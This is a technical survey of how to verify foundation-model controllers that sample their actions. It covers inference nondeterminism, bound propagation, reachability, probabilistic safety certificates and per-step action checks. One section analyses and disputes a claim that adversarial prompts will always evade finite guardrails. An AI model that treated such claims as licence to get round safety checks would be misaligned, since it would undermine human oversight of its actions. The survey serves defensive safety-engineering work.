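# Verifying nondeterministic AI controllers: proofs for each step and monitoring of average prediction quality

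## Controllers that sample their actions, and what a proof about them could say

A controller is the part of a system that decides what the system does next, such as a thermostat or the software that works out how hard a driverless car should brake. Engineers have begun to control physical and software systems with foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on broad collections of text, images or recorded behaviour and then adapted to particular tasks. Most of these controllers sample their actions. They compute a probability for each possible action and then draw one according to those probabilities, so the same situation can produce different behaviour. This makes it harder to say what a safety proof about the controller would establish. It also raises the question of whether evidence that is easier to obtain, a running record of how well the model predicts what happens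 next, could replace the proof.

### The control loop

A controller repeatedly observes the state of a system, chooses an action, and observes the state that follows. The system and its surroundings are called the plant. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) writes this loop for a self-driving car as (ctrl; plant)*, which means one control step followed by a stretch of continuous motion, repeated any number of times. In Autoware, the open-source driving software that Ishii analyses, each stretch lasts at most 0.03 seconds by default.

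Software agents run the same kind of loop. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe it for a customer-support agent in *The Token Not Taken*. The state holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy, the available tools and the condition of the order database. A language model reads a version of that state and generates text. Ordinary code parses the text into an action, such as looking up an order. The database returns a result, which the agent adds to its state before the next round. The plant here is the database and anything else the tools can access.

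The usual candidate for a machine controller that samples its actions is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA treat actions as extra vocabulary and generate them piece by piece, as a language model generates words. Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a whole trajectory. Speed is a problem for both. A plain diffusion controller often makes only one or two decisions a second on robot hardware. Developers therefore compress the model, or use a small network for fast control and the large one for slower reasoning. One compression method raised the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60 decisions a second.

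*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model of this type. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion as input and generates a short chain of reasoning. It also outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second over roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA has tested it on real urban roads.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that foundation models should help describe the scene and suggest plans but should not directly control the machine. They point out that a strong benchmark score for the model does not establish that the car or drone around it behaves correctly, because safety requirements concern objects, distances and timing, and information can be lost at every boundary between sensor, model and motor. Their advice does not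 remove the problem, because a suggested plan that nobody checks has the same effect as a command.

### Why the same situation can produce different actions

Sampling is the obvious source of variation. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

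The temperature $T$ sets how spread out the probabilities are. A separate routine, the decoder, then draws a token. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a support agent has four possible next steps. At temperature 1 it looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. At temperature 0.5 the probability of a denial falls to 0.001. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. Such a small probability matters more for a machine than for a chatbot, because at ten decisions a second, an action with a steady probability of 0.001 occurs about once every 100 seconds. Some decoders keep only the few most probable tokens, so the actions a controller can take depend on the decoder's settings as well as on the network.

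Many robot models use flow matching instead. Such a model draws random noise once and then transforms it, typically in ten small steps, into a "chunk" of future actions (*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, 2026). *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the same policy can also run with fresh noise at each of the ten steps. In that system, the robot carries out the first five actions of a chunk without taking a new observation, so each decision by the model covers five actions.

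Engineers can remove this kind of variation fairly easily. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If engineers fix the seed and everything else the computation depends on, the output repeats. They can also make the decoder always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero.

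In practice, a model run at temperature zero does not always give the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

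The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one such swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*: in one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

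Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for language models, and its evidence is good, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives identical bits every time. The order changes because a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. One user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

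Changes of model version also cause variation, but they get less attention. A provider can replace the model behind a service, or the software it runs on, and the customer cannot restore the old behaviour by fixing the seed. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, recommend recording the prompt, model version and inference settings for every run. A version change is a bigger problem for proofs than for record-keeping, because a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next.

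### Reproducible inference

Most of the 2025 and 2026 work on this subject tries to make the arithmetic reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt then came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a separate workload that took 26 with the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a busy server, where a single request that needs reproducible output can force the whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%.

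Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ship modes built on this idea. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes against a stricter definition of determinism. It requires that, for a fixed model and set-up, requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce scores that match bit for bit, however the server splits, groups or caches the work. On one small model, Gemma3-4B, every "deterministic" configuration they tried failed some comparisons in every category of test. Their own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons. Results can also change with the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) handles this by making the order of summation depend only on the shape of the problem, so the one remaining assumption is that each chip does 32-bit arithmetic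 correctly.

If all of this succeeds, identical inputs give identical outputs, but the controller may still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that their definition is not one of functional correctness, and a controller that accelerates towards the same obstacle in the same way on every run would satisfy it. Repeatability still lets investigators replay an incident. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, it also lets an outside checker rerun the model once and test for exact equality, provided the model, software and device are all the same. The benefit is smaller for a vehicle, because a camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice. The result for one image implies nothing about the next, slightly different one, and when two outputs are nearly tied, the controller's choice can change between the two images.

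Variation between runs is acceptable if each result meets conditions fixed in advance. Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs of a coding agent told to make a payment system reject invalid account numbers. Two runs produce different code that passes every test, and both are acceptable. The other uses a software library that is not on the approved list, so the process rejects it.

### Nondeterministic and stochastic

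The papers on reproducible inference call any output that varies between runs "nondeterministic". Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, uses the word more narrowly. In that field, a nondeterministic system can do more than one thing in the same situation, and the choice has no probability attached to it. A stochastic system makes its choices according to probabilities, which may be unknown.

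Ishii's car model shows why the narrow sense is useful. Its controller may assign any number to the acceleration and the curvature, and a test then blocks values outside stated limits. A safety formula is true only if the property holds "after every possible execution", regardless of how often each value would occur. A proof of the formula therefore covers every controller whose outputs pass the test, whether it is a conventional program or a foundation model, but someone still has to establish that the real controller's outputs pass.

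A Markov decision process combines both kinds of choice. As *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes it, the system first selects an action nondeterministically, and the action then determines a probability distribution over next states. Modellers use the nondeterministic choice to represent a hostile environment or information they lack. The probability of a crash therefore has no single value until someone supplies a scheduler, which is a rule for making the nondeterministic choices. Without one, an analyst works with the highest and lowest probabilities over all schedulers, which *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines.

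A foundation-model controller has both stochastic and nondeterministic parts. Its sampling is stochastic, and for token-based models the software computes the probabilities and can log them. Server load and version changes are better treated as nondeterministic, since a user has no probability distribution for them. Treating everything as nondeterministic is more cautious because it requires no trust in the model's own probabilities, but then an action with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as the most common one. The softmax gives every token some probability, so the set of possible outputs may include every action the vocabulary can express. In that case, the proof fails unless something outside the network limits the actions.

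### Deterministic references

To judge a model's outputs, engineers need to compare them with a deterministic reference, which is a fixed model, solver or conventional controller that always gives the same output for the same input. The simplest is an equation of motion. Ishii uses the kinematic bicycle model, which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel and computes its position, heading and speed from the steering angle and acceleration. A simulator can include more of the physics. The Autoware tools offer a lightweight simulator and another built on a game engine. When the equations have no closed-form solution, the reference can be a validated numerical solver, meaning that its developers have bounded its errors or checked its results against known answers.

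All of these predict what will happen if the system takes a given action. A conventional controller instead outputs the action a trusted design would take. Autoware's speed controller is a PID controller, so it sets the acceleration from the current gap between actual and desired speed, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change. Its memory has to count as part of the input, or it will look nondeterministic. If a foundation model disagrees with the equation of motion about where the car will be, at least one of them is mistaken, but if it disagrees with the PID controller about how hard to brake, both actions may be acceptable.

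A deterministic reference can still be inaccurate. The bicycle model, for instance, leaves out tyre slip. Two deterministic references can also contradict each other, and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) studies this for two implementations of the same computation.

### Three claims about safety

A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. Here $\varphi(s,a)$ means that taking action $a$ in state $s$ keeps the system within its specification, and $A(s)$ is the set of actions the model could produce in state $s$. People who call a controller "verified" may mean any of the following.

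- Every output the model could give is safe: $\varphi(s,a)$ holds for every state $s$ in an agreed range and every $a$ in $A(s)$.
- This output is safe: $\varphi(s_t,a_t)$ holds for the one action $a_t$ that the model has just proposed in the current state $s_t$.
- Outputs have been good on average: over $n$ steps the mean error $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$ has stayed below some limit, where $e_t$ measures how far the model's prediction at step $t$ was from the reference or from what happened.

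Engineers can try to establish the claim about every output before the system runs, usually by reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every state the outputs could lead to. The claim about this output can be checked only after the model produces it. Trusted code then has perhaps a few milliseconds to run an action check, which tests whether the proposed action keeps the system within its specification. If the action fails, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over. Proofs of either claim count as per-step proofs because they establish a property at each control step. The two claims are easy to confuse, but ten thousand proposed actions that passed the check do not show that the model cannot propose a bad one.

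The claim about averages concerns the past. It comes from an aggregate monitor, a program that tracks prediction quality while the system runs. The monitor grades each probabilistic prediction with a formula called a scoring rule. The specification is not part of this claim, and the difficult part of the subject is working out whether the claim can still support a conclusion about safety.

A car can be clear of an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop, so $\varphi$ has to cover more than the next instant. Proofs therefore usually rely on a safe set, which is a set of states where, from every state, at least one available action keeps the system in the set.

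### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

One small example can illustrate all of these ideas. A vehicle travels at $v$ metres per second straight towards a stationary obstacle $d$ metres away. Its controller makes one decision per step, each step lasts $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 4 m/s². The specification requires $d$ to always stay above zero.

At each step a foundation model receives $d$ and $v$ and produces two things: a proposed acceleration $a$ (negative for braking), which it samples, and a prediction of the vehicle's next position, expressed here as the distance that will remain. The deterministic reference is the equation of motion:

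$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\Delta, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}a_t\Delta^2$$

This holds unless the vehicle stops partway through the step, in which case the vehicle stays where it stopped. For example, if $d = 30$ and $v = 10$ and the model samples $a = -2$, the reference gives a new speed of 9.8 m/s and a remaining distance of 29.01 m, so a prediction of 29.10 m would be off by 9 cm. If the model samples $a = +1$ from the same state, the reference gives 10.1 m/s and 28.995 m.

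On a straight road, these are the same equations that NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* uses to compute positions from accelerations. Its positions therefore always satisfy the equations, whereas the model in the example predicts the position itself and can get it wrong.

Ten decisions a second is realistic but fairly fast. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, just under the 100 milliseconds available for each decision. *FlashDrive* (2026), a project to speed up such models, measured about 704 milliseconds for the unoptimised Alpamayo 1 and 155 after its changes. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels about seven metres while waiting 704 milliseconds for its next decision.

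## Proving properties of the model itself

To prove that every output of a model is safe, an engineer has to reason about infinitely many inputs, because an input such as the distance to an obstacle can take any value in a range. Neural-network verifiers do this by computing with whole sets of inputs. The method works well on small networks that always give the same output for the same input. Most of the difficulty with foundation models comes from their being large, nondeterministic, or both.

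### Pushing bounds through a network

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $U$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier tries to show that no $x$ in $X$ gives an output in $U$. If it finds an $x$ that does, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it runs out of time or its bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown".

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s and the network sets its acceleration $a$ from the distance $d$ to the obstacle:

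$$h_1=\max(0,\,d-14),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,d-18),\qquad a=-4+h_1-h_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. This network brakes fully when the obstacle is within 14 m, eases off between 14 and 18 m, and coasts beyond that. We want to prove that it never accelerates when $d$ is between 16 and 20 m. This is true because $a$ rises from −2 at 16 m to 0 at 18 m and stays there.

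The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value. Here $h_1$ lies between 2 and 6, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at most $-4+6-0=2$ and at least $-4+2-2=-4$. These bounds don't rule out an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the verifier returns "unknown".

The bound is loose because it combines $h_1=6$, which happens only at 20 m, with $h_2=0$, which happens only at 18 m or less. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two neurons share an input, and in a deeper network each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide. The bounds are still sound, meaning that every actual output lies inside them, so an interval proof that succeeds is valid.

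Splitting the input range into smaller cells tightens the upper bound on $a$, but slowly. For any cell beyond 18 m, the bound equals the width of the cell. Cells 10 cm wide therefore prove that $a\le 0.1$, but no finite number of cells proves that $a\le 0$.

Better tools keep each neuron's bound as a linear function of the input. On this range $h_1$ is exactly $d-14$. The graph of $h_2$ has a kink at 18 m, but it always lies on or above the line $\alpha(d-18)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives

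$$a\;\le\;(d-18)-\alpha(d-18)\;=\;(1-\alpha)(d-18)$$

The bound is 2 with $\alpha=0$, as before, but 0 with $\alpha=1$, which proves the property in one pass. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. When that is not enough, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases (for example, one with a neuron on and one with it off) and bounds each case separately. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place among 13 tools in the field's annual contest.

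Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so the judges could count one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as both correct. From 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed software set-up. Borderline cases can still depend on the rounding, so an engineer with the network above would be wise to prove $a\le 0.01$ with some margin.

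### Closing the loop with the plant

Safety depends on more than the next instant, so the proof has to include the plant. The verifier starts with a set of states and computes the set of actions the network could take from them. It then applies the equation of motion to both sets to get the next set of states, and repeats. If none of the sets of states contains a state with $d\le 0$, every trajectory from the starting set is safe for the number of steps computed.

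Suppose the vehicle starts anywhere from 16 to 20 m from the obstacle, at exactly 10 m/s. With the tight action range of −2 to 0, its speed after one step is between 9.8 and 10 m/s and its distance is between 15 and 19.01 m. After a second step, its speed is between 9.5 and 10 m/s, which is essentially the true range. The loose interval bounds give 9.2 to 10.3 m/s after two steps, a range more than twice as wide. The vehicle needs up to about 30 steps to stop, and it stops roughly three metres short of the obstacle. An error that doubles the speed range in two steps can easily exceed that margin in 30.

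Separate ranges for distance and speed lose information even when each range is tight. After the first step, the nearest vehicle is always the slowest because it was the one that braked, but the ranges also allow a vehicle that is both near and fast. Some tools therefore use star sets, which describe states as a centre plus weighted directions, with linear limits on the weights. A star set can record that nearer vehicles are slower. Zheng and colleagues cite a case study that used star sets to verify an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. It is a useful precedent because the proof covers the controller and a model of the car together.

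### What the tools have verified

The closed-loop problems that researchers use to compare tools are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a friendly competition, in which four tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The benchmark closest to the vehicle example is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool has to show that for the next five seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. Each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. In another benchmark, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons controls a model of a car that has to reach a target region.

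VNN-COMP tests the network without a plant, so its networks can be much larger. Its benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. However, a typical benchmark question is whether the label stays the same for all images within a tiny distance of one given image. A driving controller needs a proof that covers every image the road could produce, a vastly larger set. The organisers penalise false proofs heavily, deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a correct one. One entrant, ACT, compares its computed bounds with actual runs of the network to catch bugs in the verifier.

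Cameras add another problem because no equation gives the image that a camera would record in a given state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, replaced the camera with a small network that draws a 96 × 96 grey image from the physical state. They could then propagate sets of states through the artificial camera, the controller and the dynamics for 20 steps. They did this for three standard control exercises and a braking task, in which a car starts 6 to 8 m behind a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s and must stop within 3.5 m of it without hitting it. Each controller has about 37,000 parameters.

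The verifier divided the starting states into cells and had 400 seconds on a CPU, or 800 for the two tasks with four state variables. The table gives the share of starting states that the verifier left undecided.

| Task | Interval bounds, even splitting | Linear bounds, even splitting | Linear bounds, action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive a car up a hill) | 27.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
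| Pendulum (swing to upright) | 100% | 22.7% | 4.3% |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 100% | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Braking | 89.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% |

Action-guided splitting cuts a cell along whichever variable makes the controller behave most differently in simulation. In the braking task, more than half of the cuts were along brake strength or a constant background deceleration, which aren't visible in the image but change the distance in later frames. Even so, over half of the braking states remained undecided, and the decided states can include ones where the verifier proved that the car fails. Tighter bounds take longer to compute. On single cells of the braking task, one method produced bounds less than half as wide as the linear bounds in the table, but took 98 seconds per cell instead of about two.

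Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the artificial camera. In the braking task, trajectories with the artificial camera differed from those with the original images by 4.45% of the state range on average. The original images came from the driving simulator CARLA, so this figure does not include any difference between simulated images and those from a real road camera.

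### When the output is sampled

The controllers in all these benchmarks give one action for each input. A softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, so a controller that samples directly from one can produce an unsafe output. If the decoder keeps only the most probable tokens, engineers can still rule out unsafe outputs by proving that it always discards the unsafe tokens. Otherwise, they can only prove a bound on the probability of an unsafe output.

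Bound propagation can supply that bound for a single step, because the scores that go into the softmax are an ordinary deterministic function of the input. Suppose a verifier proves that the score of an unsafe token is always at least $c$ below the highest score. The formula for the softmax then gives

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}\le e^{-c/T}$$

At temperature 1, a proved gap of 7 keeps the probability below 0.001.

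For models that start from random noise, such as flow-matching policies, the verifier can treat the noise as an extra input that may take any value in some range, but this widens the bounds. Geng and colleagues compared their artificial camera with one that also took two random numbers, and the random version made the final bounds between 1.9 and 69 times wider. If the noise is Gaussian, any finite range also leaves out some of the probability.

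The crude way to extend a bound from one step to a whole journey is to add up the probabilities. With a 0.001 chance of an unsafe action at each of ten decisions a second, the total reaches 1 after 100 seconds and the bound becomes useless. This method also counts every unsafe action as a crash, although a vehicle that coasts for a tenth of a second can usually still stop.

A supermartingale certificate takes this into account. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state $s$, roughly a measure of danger, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

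- $B(s)\ge 0$ for every state.
- $B(s)\ge 1$ for every unsafe state.
- $\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le B(s)$ for every safe state, so that on average the danger never increases.

If they all hold, then

$$\Pr(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state})\;\le\;B(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping the process at the moment it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of $B$ can never exceed its starting value. If the process has become unsafe by time $t$ with probability $q$, the expected value is at least $q\times 1$, so $q\le B(s_0)$. The argument works for every $t$, which means that the bound holds for an unlimited time. It is a case of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

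The vehicle gives a concrete case. Let it travel at 10 m/s with the obstacle 15.5 m ahead. Full braking takes $v^2/8=12.5$ m, so the margin $m=d-v^2/8$ is 3 m. Suppose that at each step the model brakes fully with probability 0.999 and coasts with probability 0.001. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, while coasting for one step reduces it by $v\Delta$, at most 1 m. Let $R(v)$ be the expected margin that the vehicle will still lose before it stops. From 10 m/s it needs 25 braking steps, and adding up the expected losses gives $R(10)\approx 0.013$ m. The certificate is

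$$B=\frac{3-m+R(v)}{3}$$

$B$ is never negative, because the margin cannot grow. A crash means that $m\le 0$, which makes $B$ at least 1. The expected value of $B$ stays constant, because $R$ falls by exactly the loss expected at each step. $B$ starts at $0.013/3$, so the probability of a crash is at most 0.43%.

The model has about a 2.5% chance of coasting at least once before the vehicle stops, so the certificate gives a tighter bound than counting every lapse as a crash. An exponential certificate lowers the bound to less than 1 in 70,000. A badly chosen $B$ can therefore give a much looser bound for the same controller.

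This example depends mainly on two assumptions. The 0.001 must hold for every image that could accompany a given state, whether in rain, low sun or good light. The model must also make a new random draw at each step. If one draw commits the vehicle to five actions, a single unlucky draw can make it coast through all five, which at this speed uses up 5 m, the whole margin.

Engineers generally can't write $B$ by hand for a realistic system, but they can train a second neural network to serve as $B$ and use bound propagation to check the conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists learned certificate functions among the main approaches to making learned controllers safe. The same family includes control barrier functions, which engineers mostly use to filter individual actions.

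### Statistical estimates for language models

For models too large to verify, researchers can estimate how often small changes to the input alter the output. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) does this with the RoMA method. It defines a classifier's probabilistic local robustness as the probability that its label stays the same when the input moves at random within a small distance $\epsilon$.

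RoMA can test a language model without needing its weights. It starts with a sentence that the model must classify as positive or negative in sentiment, replaces words with others of similar meaning to produce up to 1,000 variants, and runs the model on each. It records the confidence of the runner-up label, which shows how close the model came to changing its answer. RoMA then checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and calculates the probability of a changed label from the fitted curve.

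RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact results on networks small enough for an exact method to count the failures. It took less than 16 minutes on a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the exact method had not finished after 24 hours.

An error of 1% is impressive when comparing models but large for a controller. At ten decisions a second, a 1% failure rate means one failure every ten seconds on average. Counting failures directly would not help much, because 1,000 trials without a failure only support a rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. RoMA can report smaller rates because it extrapolates along a fitted curve, so its result depends on the curve being right where there is no data. Testing random changes also gives little information about inputs that an attacker chooses, and a label that stays the same under every change may still be wrong.

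### Which obstacles are matters of principle

Scale is the obvious obstacle. Grover and colleagues put the size of OpenVLA-7B, a robot model with about seven billion parameters, at roughly 14 GB, nearly 200,000 times the size of the controllers in the camera benchmarks. Verifying a network is also an NP-complete problem, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This is still an engineering limit, though a severe one, because NP-completeness does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. α,β-CROWN can already process transformers, the type of network behind most foundation models. It is less clear whether its bounds would stay tight enough through dozens of large layers to prove anything useful, and the loose bounds on the much smaller braking benchmark are not encouraging.

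Bound propagation requires all of a model's weights, which companies that sell access to the model usually keep secret. Their customers then can't run the verifier themselves. This barrier is commercial, because the company could run the verifier itself or give an auditor access to the weights.

Version changes are a problem in principle, because a proof does not carry over to new weights, but how much they matter in practice depends on how long it takes to repeat the proof. A provider can rerun a one-hour proof before each release, but a proof that takes a year will be out of date before it is finished.

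More computing power will not supply the missing specification. The requirement that $d$ stays above zero concerns the physical world, but the model receives pixels, so someone has to specify which images a camera could record when an obstacle is 16 m away. Engineers can derive good approximations from geometry in orderly settings such as a runway or a marked lane, and they can train a network to simulate the camera in others. They still have to check by measurement whether the approximation matches the real camera, because no proof about the model can establish that. Text poses the same problem, since no formula identifies every sentence that asks for a refund.

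Specifications that mention only the output, such as "the acceleration never exceeds 1 m/s², whatever the image" or "no refund above 100 dollars", are precise and need no model of the inputs. Such limits are worth proving, but a limit on acceleration is usually too weak to rule out a crash, because the right acceleration depends on where the obstacle is.

### Two impossibility theorems

Some writers use theorems of logic to argue that proofs about AI systems are impossible in principle. One such theorem is Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this to software agents and gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property.

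The theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas a fixed network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. A computer can represent only finitely many such inputs, so an algorithm could in principle answer the question by trying them all, however long that takes. The theorem does apply to code that an agent writes and runs itself.

The other argument received much more attention. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. IEEE Security & Privacy had published the paper in May. In the announcement, Vassilev summarized the result as meaning that some hostile prompt will always get past a finite list of safeguards, however carefully a company writes it.

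The paper, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy $\Pi$ that blocks certain prompts and a checker $C_\Pi(T,p)$ that returns 1 if $p$ is a valid proof of the statement $T$. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement $T_\Pi$ for which

$$C_\Pi(T_\Pi,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every } p$$

At least one true statement about the forbidden prompts has no proof that the checker accepts. A companion theorem extends this result to real systems, which limit prompt length.

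In the proof, $T_\Pi$ is the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length greater than $n$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that $x$. For large $n$, this program is much shorter than $n$, because it only has to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used the same argument in his version of Gödel's theorem.

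The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about that length. The proof therefore does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Nothing evades a guardrail that rejects every prompt, though such a guardrail is useless, and one that accepts only a short list of approved commands can be both robust and useful. The NIST announcement's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and to plan for recovery when one succeeds, is sensible given the record of real attacks, even without the theorem.

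The result does not cover a fixed controller with a narrow specification in any case. Vassilev applies the theorems to systems containing undesirable information that must be protected from extraction through prompts, and a braking controller contains no such information. Its specification limits a few numbers, and for the two-neuron network above the proof took one line. If a robot model also accepts spoken instructions, an attacker may well find words that make it propose a dangerous movement, but a limit on the movement itself can hold regardless of the words.

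### Verifying contracts and interfaces instead

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues argued that engineers should stop trying to prove the whole foundation model correct. The model is large, random and open-ended, and the properties that matter for safety mostly concern how perception, planning and movement fit together. They propose instead verifying the parts that engineers can specify exactly and check independently.

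The resulting plan, called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, limits foundation models to advising, uses testing to look for failures of the whole system, and uses formal verification for the connections between components. While the system runs, a separate layer can hand control to a verified fallback controller, an arrangement known as Simplex.

The plan calls for verifying contracts, interfaces and transformations. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Interfaces must preserve meaning as well as format, so that the receiving component does not read metres as feet or treat an uncertain detection as certain. Transformations turn one description into another, such as a detected shape into the statement "obstacle ahead". An error in a transformation can produce a well-formed but false statement, and every later proof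 then relies on it.

For the vehicle, the contract for perception might be that the reported distance is within 0.5 m of the true distance in daylight. The braking component could then guarantee that the vehicle stops in time whenever the reported distance is that accurate. This second guarantee is easy to prove because it involves only the equation of motion and an extra 0.5 m of margin. Zheng and colleagues note that if a new version of the perception model meets the same contract and the interfaces still hold, engineers need not verify the complete system again.

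The difficult part is now the contract for perception. Nobody can prove that a camera model's error is always within 0.5 m, for the reasons that apply to any specification over images, so the evidence has to be statistical. Zheng and colleagues accept this and say that contracts are not formal guarantees by themselves. They offer an agenda and report no system built this way from end to end. The approach is still the more promising one for a model with billions of parameters, because it replaces an unmanageable proof with a small proof and one measurable assumption. However, the proof about braking assumes the 0.5 m bound, so if the perception error is 0.8 m one day, the vehicle may hit the obstacle even though the proof is valid.

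## Checking each proposed action before it is carried out

Engineers can prove a system safe without verifying its neural network by putting a small piece of trusted code between the network and the motors. This code checks each action the network proposes and passes it on only if it is safe. The proof then covers an equation of motion and a few lines of code, so it holds for any model, however large or random.

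### The induction argument

Write $\tilde a_t$ for the action the model proposes at step $t$, and $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $S$ be a safe set in which no state breaks the specification. The trusted code applies one rule:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\tilde a_t & \text{if } f(s_t,\tilde a_t)\in S\\[2pt] \text{the fallback action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

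Suppose the system is in $S$ at step $t$. If the code admits the proposal, the next state is in $S$, because the code has tested for this. If the code rejects the proposal, the fallback controller acts, and engineers have proved beforehand that its action leads from any state in $S$ to a state in $S$. A system that starts in $S$ therefore remains in $S$ after any number of steps.

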